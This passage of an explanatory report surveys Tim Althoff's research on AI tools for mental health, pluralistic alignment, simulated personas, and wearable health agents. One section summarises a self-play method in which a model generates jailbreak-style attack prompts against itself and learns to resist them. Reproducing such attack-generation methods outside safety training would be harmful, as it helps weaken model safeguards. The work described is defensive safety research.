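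Of the 1,922 people whose emotions the researchers compared before and after, 67.6 percent felt the emotion less strongly, 24.6 percent felt no change, and 7.8 percent felt worse. About 66 percent said the reframe had helped them deal with the thought.

All 1,922 used the tool, so these figures can't show how many would have calmed down anyway or after filling in an ordinary worksheet. The study randomly assigned people only to different versions of the tool. In the clearest of those comparisons, people who could ask for a particular kind of reframe reported a drop of 2.19 points, against 1.77 for people who couldn't. The two groups did not differ on the other measures. Of the 43,347 people who agreed to take part, 64 percent left before the final survey, and the results leave them out. That is a good retention rate for online self-help tools, which commonly lose 70 percent or more, but people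 who found the exercise useless or upsetting may well have been more likely to leave.

The tool worked less well for some of the people who might need it most. Those with hopeless thoughts reported a drop of only 1.11 points, compared with an average of 1.89. Lonely people and teenagers found their reframes less helpful than others did. The study included teenagers from the age of 13, and the university's ethics board waived parental permission, partly because having to discuss their distress with parents could put young people at risk. The teenagers' lower ratings were partly due to language. When the system rewrote its suggestions in simpler, more casual words for a random half of them, average helpfulness rose from about 2.8 to 3.2 on a five-point scale, while adults showed no such gain.

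Sharma and colleagues measured relief only at the end of a single session. Seventy percent of people expected to remember the reframe, and 67 percent said they had learned how to handle future negative thoughts, but these were predictions made minutes after the exercise. The researchers also worried that a tool that does the reframing for people removes the effort that would teach them to do it. They proposed checking whether users later catch and reframe negative thoughts in daily life, which would take a longer study.

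The Allen School's *'Bold,' 'positive' and 'unparalleled'* reported in 2025 that more than 160,000 people had used the tool. In the same article, Althoff said that Sharma's research had improved services that support more than 10 million people a year. That figure covers everyone the services support, and most of them may never have used Sharma's software.

### Language models as therapists

While the group was building tools for narrow tasks, many people began using general chatbots as therapists. In *A Computational Framework for Behavioral Assessment of LLM Therapists*, Yu Ying Chiu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 2 with human therapists. Chiu and Sharma contributed equally, and the first version appeared in January 2024.

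For the human comparison, the researchers used 259 conversations in motivational interviewing, a therapy that helps people find their own reasons to change. Experts had already labeled each conversation as high or low quality. The models, told to act as professional therapists, wrote single replies within real therapy transcripts and held whole conversations with simulated clients. Software then labeled every message with whichever of 13 techniques it contained, such as reflecting on the client's emotions, asking about experiences, or solving problems. The researchers compared how often each technique appeared, when it first appeared, and what the client had said just before it.

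The models gave too much advice. GPT-4 offered solutions 32 percentage points more often than the average human therapist, and more often than even the bad therapists. It also asked fewer questions about the client's experiences. But all four models reflected on clients' needs and strengths more than even the good therapists did. The table summarizes all the comparisons.

| Model | Closer to high-quality therapy | Closer to low-quality therapy | Not clearly different from average |
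|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 33.7% | 32.1% | 34.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 28.7% | 37.6% | 33.7% |
| Llama 2, 70B | 38.4% | 24.8% | 36.7% |
| Llama 2, 13B | 28.2% | 24.8% | 47.0% |

Chiu and colleagues concluded that the models often behave more like low-quality therapists than high-quality ones. Their totals support that only for GPT-3.5, while the other three models' results are mixed or slightly better than mixed. Their conclusion is stronger if rushing to advice matters more than the other behaviors, as earlier research on the relationship between therapist and client suggests. The labels were also rough, since the software scored only 58 out of 100 on a standard accuracy measure for the therapists' techniques. The study covered which techniques the models used and when, but not how skillfully they used them or whether anyone got better.

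The researchers suspected that the models' tendency to give advice comes from training them to give answers that raters find helpful right away, while therapy aims at change over many sessions. They mentioned pluralistic alignment, which takes account of people's different values, as one possible remedy. A simpler remedy, instructing the model to do less problem-solving, reduced the share of GPT-4's messages with solutions from 47.6 to 26.5 percent. The other three models followed such instructions only some of the time.

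All four models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results don't cover the chatbots people confide in now. If GPT-4 could change its style on request, newer models probably can too, but few users know what to ask for. Nobody appears to have published a comparable test of 2026 models against good and bad human therapy. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI* (2026) describes safety testing as especially underdeveloped, even as more people turn to general-purpose models for support. One obstacle is that existing guidelines for assessing risk were written for clinicians who see a patient over time, and they don't fit a single piece of text from an AI.

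Sharma's dissertation, *Human-AI Collaboration to Support Mental Health and Well-Being* (2024), includes HAILEY, the reframing tool and the comparison with human therapists. It won the Association for Computing Machinery's Doctoral Dissertation Award. Sharma now works at Microsoft.

### Better tests, and the question of replacement

Althoff returned to the problem of testing in *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (Arnaout, Goel and colleagues, 2026), which he wrote with 15 others. The team, led by Hiba Arnaout of the Technical University of Darmstadt, reviewed 135 language technology papers on mental health from the previous five years. Half of the papers relied only on standard technical scores, such as how closely a model's text matches a reference text. More than half didn't have people judge the results, and over a third didn't discuss the limits of their evaluation.

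Arnaout and colleagues argue that the right test depends on what a tool is for. They separate tools that assess people, tools that try to help them, and tools that summarize information for clinicians, and ask four questions about each:

- Does it do what it is meant to do?
- Does it do so consistently, across time and for different groups?
- Can people use it in real conditions?
- Does it stay effective and safe as users and circumstances change?

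Answering the first question might involve checking a screening tool's scores against established measures of depression. For a chatbot, it involves checking whether people improve and whether any are harmed.

HAILEY and the reframing tool meet some of these standards fairly well. Clinicians helped design them, real users tried them, and the reframing study checked which groups benefited less. The last question remains open for both, because neither study followed anyone beyond a single session.

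The HAILEY paper, which Althoff co-wrote, argues that in a field as risky as mental health support, AI should "augment, rather than replace" what people can do. One reason it gives is that the language models of the time could produce toxic, biased or unsafe text, which can be deadly when someone is suicidal. Better models could weaken that argument. The paper's other reasons, that a person who can reject a bad suggestion is a safeguard and that replies written by AI alone lose authenticity, depend less on the technology. The comparison of AI and human therapists likewise includes a notice that it doesn't advocate using language models in therapy.

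The reframing tool is harder to reconcile with this position because it involves no human helper. The person seeking help decides the final wording, but no one else reads the AI's suggestions before that person sees them. Althoff and his coauthors present the tool as an improvement on the self-help worksheet, not a replacement for therapy, and intend it for people who can't find a therapist, are on a waiting list, or want help between sessions.

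## Differing human values, model behavior and health agents, 2024 to 2026

In July 2024, Althoff and eleven other researchers published *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. The position paper is about pluralistic alignment, which is alignment that allows for people's differing values. Taylor Sorensen, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, led the work. Althoff was the eleventh author, and Sorensen's adviser, Yejin Choi, was the last. Sorensen's dissertation, *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* (2025), grew out of this research. Sorensen thanks Althoff in it as one of several professors who gave help and mentorship, but he wasn't on the dissertation committee.

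Most alignment training reduces people's preferences to a single score. Raters compare a model's answers, software learns to predict which answers they prefer overall, and the model is trained to give answers the software scores highly. If 60 percent of raters like one answer and 40 percent another, the model may learn to give the more popular one nearly every time. Sorensen and colleagues wanted to preserve such disagreements, partly so that people can adapt a model to their own values, and partly because a few models that all give the same answers could make people think more alike.

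### Three kinds of pluralism

The roadmap's main contribution was to separate several meanings of "pluralism". *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of the field, illustrates these meanings with one question, whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Residents might want to expand them broadly, expand them with exemptions, or leave them as they are.

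A model with Overton pluralism covers all the reasonable answers in one reply, so it would describe all three positions. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society treats as acceptable.

With steerable pluralism, a model reflects whichever perspective the user chooses. For example, a user could tell it to prioritize access for people with limited mobility, and all its arguments would then reflect that priority.

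Distributional pluralism concerns how often a model gives each answer. Suppose 60 percent of residents want broad expansion, 30 percent want exemptions and 10 percent want no change. A model that matched them would give those answers 60, 30 and 10 percent of the time. If it gives them 95, 5 and 0 percent of the time instead, one way to measure the error is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences:

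½ × (|0.95 − 0.60| + |0.05 − 0.30| + |0 − 0.10|) = ½ × 0.70 = 0.35

In other words, 35 of every 100 answers would have to change for the model to match the city.

The roadmap uses a different measure, the Jensen-Shannon distance. It compares both sets of percentages with the average of the two, here 77.5, 17.5 and 5 percent. If P is the population, Q the model and M the average, then

distance = √(½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M))

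where KL(P, M) is the sum, over all answers, of P × log(P / M). Comparing P with Q directly would give infinity whenever a model never gives an answer that some people choose, and using the average avoids this. In the example the distance is 0.39 with base-2 logarithms, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap).

A model's distribution of answers can be close to a group's and still omit a minority's answer. Wu and Bodhwani give the example of a group that splits 70/20/10 and a model that answers 70/30/0. The total variation distance is only 0.1, but the model never gives the answer that one person in ten would choose.

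### Three kinds of benchmark

Sorensen and colleagues also proposed three ways to test models without hiding disagreement in a single score.

A multi-objective benchmark reports each quality separately. Suppose model A scores 90 for helpfulness and 60 for harmlessness, model B scores 70 and 85, and model C scores 65 and 80. Model B beats C on both, so C ranks below B. A and B both rank at the top, because choosing between them depends on how much harmlessness matters for the job.

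A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can move between such positions on request. The tester picks several ways of weighing the qualities, steers the model toward each, and adds up the results:

score = sum over all weightings f of f(model steered toward f)

A model that strikes one balance between values very well but can't shift to another would do poorly on the test. The test assumes that people can trade one value against another at some rate. The paper acknowledges that many philosophers who believe in plural values reject this assumption, and that its approach is incompatible with their view.

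For a jury-pluralistic benchmark, researchers estimate how each member of a chosen group would rate a reply, then combine the ratings with an explicit rule. One family of rules has a setting, α, for how much inequality between jurors matters:

group rating = (average of each rating^(1 − α))^(1 / (1 − α))

Suppose three jurors rate one reply 9, 9 and 1, and another 6, 6 and 5. At α = 0, the score is the ordinary average, and the first reply wins 6.3 to 5.7. At α = 1, the score is the geometric mean, and the second wins 5.6 to 4.3. As α grows without limit, only the lowest rating counts, and the second wins 5 to 1. Choosing α is a moral decision, and the benchmark makes it visible. But estimating each juror's ratings may take a lot of data, and one person's 6 may not mean the same as another's.

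### Models before and after alignment training

The paper's experiment tested whether alignment training makes models worse at matching the spread of opinion in a population. There was reason to expect this, because a base model, which has only learned to predict text, does best when it gives each continuation the probability with which people write it, and alignment training doesn't reward that.

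The researchers compared base models with aligned versions on two sets of multiple-choice questions. One was GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey results, from which they took 741 questions that people in both the United States and Japan had answered. The other was a personality test of 120 statements, such as "Make friends easily," with about 600,000 responses from around the world. For each question, they recorded the probability the model gave each answer letter. Base models don't reliably answer in the right format, so every prompt began with a few sample questions and randomly chosen answers, and the researchers averaged over five such prompts.

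The table shows the Jensen-Shannon distance from human answers before and after alignment training. Smaller is closer.

| Model | Japan | United States | Personality test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, aligned as Alpaca | 0.40 → 0.45 | 0.38 → 0.41 | 0.22 → 0.32 |
| LLaMA, aligned as Tulu | 0.40 → 0.54 | 0.38 → 0.52 | 0.22 → 0.48 |
| Llama 2, 7B | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.37 → 0.51 |
| Llama 2, 13B | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
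| Gemma, 7B | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

The aligned models' answers were further from people's in every case except GPT-3 on the personality test. That exception may mean little, because the researchers couldn't confirm that the unaligned version of GPT-3 they tested was the one OpenAI had started from. The pattern was the same for German survey answers.

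None of the models matched Japanese opinion very closely. American and Japanese answers were 0.26 apart, so a model that copied the American answers would have come closer than any model in the study did.

Much of the change came from aligned models putting nearly all their probability on one or two answers. To test whether this concentration explained all of the change, the researchers shuffled each model's probabilities among the answers, which left them equally concentrated. The distances from people's answers mostly grew, so the models contained some information about which answers people prefer.

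The models in this experiment are now history, but the pattern reappeared in newer ones. In *Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up without Althoff, the researchers tested three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on seven datasets. The standard aligned version matched the target percentages less well than the base model in 20 of 21 comparisons. (The exception was a Llama model on a task about drawing at random from an urn.)

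The same paper offers a partial remedy. Each training example describes a source, such as one person's survey responses, and then lists many of its answers in random order. The model learns to predict each answer from the description and the answers before it. Since several answers could come next, it does best by giving each one a realistic probability. Models trained this way matched the target percentages better than base models in 10 of the 21 comparisons, tied in 10 and did worse in one.

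However, these models are less suited to chatting, and they try to follow any description whatever its content, so a developer would have to add safety limits. It is also unclear how far this applies to the most capable models, because companies often don't release the base versions and outsiders can't make the comparison.

According to Sorensen, a 2024 study by Meister and colleagues found that aligned models give answers that match a population's poorly, but do much better when asked to state what percentage of people would give each answer. A model may therefore be able to estimate roughly how opinion divides and still give the majority's answer every time.

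Alignment training does not seem to damage every kind of pluralism. A 2024 study by Lake and colleagues, which Sorensen also cites, found that aligned models were better than base models at covering several views in one reply. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports one explanation, that longer conversational answers typically include a few perspectives anyway. For someone who asks a chatbot about car-free streets only once, the range of views in that reply may matter more than the range across a thousand repetitions.

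### What is reasonable, and which population counts

Somebody has to decide which answers belong in the Overton window. Counting supporters won't settle this, because many people can hold a false belief, and leaving it to developers gives a few companies power over which opinions people see. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that the window is hard to define, but say this difficulty is necessary to measure pluralism precisely. They add that their aim was to call for clearer choices, not to say whose values a model should follow. This is fair for a position paper, but it leaves developers to decide whose values to use, which is the hardest question.

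Later researchers have made the question easier to test. Wu and Bodhwani split it in two:

coverage = supported views that the model mentions / all supported views

validity = supported views that the model mentions / all views it mentions

If people hold four positions and a model lists five, three of which match, its coverage is 3/4 and its validity 3/5. Without the validity measure, a model could score well by listing as many positions as possible. Sorensen and other researchers have also built a benchmark from people's own judgments, with an automatic score that ranks models much as people do (a correlation of 0.88). Because the benchmark relies on the judgments of the people in the study rather than those of developers, its results depend on who takes part.

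There is still little work on this problem. Wu and Bodhwani sorted 29 papers by the kind of pluralism they study and the people they compare models with. Of the 38 entries (some papers counted more than once), only four concerned Overton pluralism, while 16 concerned steerable pluralism and 18 distributional pluralism. Sorensen's explanation is that researchers can reuse existing surveys for the other two, while Overton pluralism needs new data. Methods have begun to appear. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026), for example, describes how to train a single small model to give several perspectives, whereas an earlier system combined the output of several models.

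The difficulty with distributional pluralism is choosing the population. The city's car-free streets may matter most to people who live outside it and drive in. Even when the population is the right one, an average can hide large errors. Suppose a city has two equally large groups, and 80 percent of one and 20 percent of the other favor a plan. A model that swaps the two groups' figures still correctly predicts 50 percent support overall, but its total variation distance from each group is 0.6. Wu and Bodhwani use this example to argue that researchers should state whose opinions they are matching and check the groups separately. Smaller groups are harder to check because a survey may include only a handful of, say, older Buddhist women.

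In Sorensen's dissertation, a model inferred a short written description of each person's values from that person's earlier judgments, then used it to predict the person's other judgments. The descriptions kept more than 70 percent of the useful information in the earlier judgments. Demographic details such as age and sex added no significant information in most of the datasets. A model that adapts to users by their demographics may therefore be stereotyping them without gaining much accuracy.

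Steering by a stated policy has a different weakness. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) applies this kind of steering to organizations that want a model to decide cases by their own rules. In one area it covers, models gave about equally accurate answers but differed greatly in how closely they followed the intended decision process. Testing only the answers would have missed this difference, which could matter in new kinds of cases.

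"A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment" argues that not every system should have all three kinds of pluralism. It says that matching a population's spread of views may help in research on culture but not in customer support, and that it can conflict with giving every reasonable view in each reply.

### Simulated people and safer models

In 2025 Althoff wrote two papers with Natasha Jaques, a University of Washington researcher who was also at Google DeepMind. Both papers use reinforcement learning on conversations between AI systems.

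*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng et al., 2025) is about language models that play the part of people. Marwa Abdulhai of the University of California, Berkeley, led the study, and Jaques was last author. Researchers use simulated patients and students to train and test AI therapists and tutors, but the simulations tend to fall out of character. For example, a simulated patient with depression may become cheerful after a few kind words, which would make almost any AI therapist seem effective.

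Abdulhai and colleagues had a second model judge whether each line fit the assigned character, and rewarded the simulator for lines that did. For simulated patients, the share of fitting lines rose by 37.6 percent. A human evaluation supported the improvement, a useful check because the automatic test used the same measure as the training. Consistency doesn't guarantee realism, though, because real patients change their minds and sometimes get better. The researchers acknowledge that their method may penalize such changes even when they make sense.

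Althoff and Jaques jointly advised the other project, *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at ICML in 2026. Mickel Liu, a doctoral student in Althoff's group, led it with Liwei Jiang, who had also worked on the roadmap. Developers usually look for prompts that make a finished model misbehave, then retrain it to resist them, so their defenses always lag behind the attacks. In self-play, one model both writes difficult prompts and answers them, and improves at both tasks during training. Some of the prompts only look harmful, and the model loses points for refusing those, so it can't win by refusing everything.

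In the best case, the method cut the success rate of attacks by 95 percent on models that had already been through alignment training. The researchers also prove that if the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its strategy, the model's answer to every prompt is safe. The guarantee is limited because "safe" means safe according to the scoring software, and the researchers say that an exact equilibrium is hard to reach in practice.

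Althoff doesn't appear to have published views of his own on AI risk or regulation. The positions he has signed are joint and concern research more than policy. In the roadmap, he and his co-authors called for better tests of pluralism, new training methods and continued debate about what models should be aligned to. With Liu, Jiang, Jaques and others, he argued that developers should train attack and defense together instead of patching weaknesses one by one. The persona paper, which he also signed, warns against using its simulations directly in therapy or teaching without careful testing, ethical review and human involvement.

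### Wearable data and health agents

In his work with Google researchers, Althoff again uses data from wearable devices, as he did at Microsoft when he linked sleep records from a wristband to typing speed. These devices produce long series of numbers that few people can interpret, and hardly anyone writes descriptions of them that a language model could learn from.

Zhang, Ayush and colleagues (2025), in *SensorLM*, got around this by generating the descriptions automatically. Their software writes captions at several levels, from basic statistics to what the data mean. The team used it on 59.7 million hours of data from more than 103,000 people, and trained models to connect the recordings with the captions. The models outperformed earlier ones at recognizing activities without labeled training examples. However, any systematic mistakes in the software's captions could pass into the models.

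*The Anatomy of a Personal Health Agent* (2025) describes a system that answers people's questions about their own health. A coordinating program divides each request among three AI agents. One analyzes the person's data, one contributes medical knowledge, and one acts as a health coach. If someone asks about poor sleep, the first might find the bad nights, the second might suggest possible causes, and the third might help the person choose something to change. The researchers evaluated the complete system with users and health experts, using open-ended conversations, and present it as a basis for future health agents.
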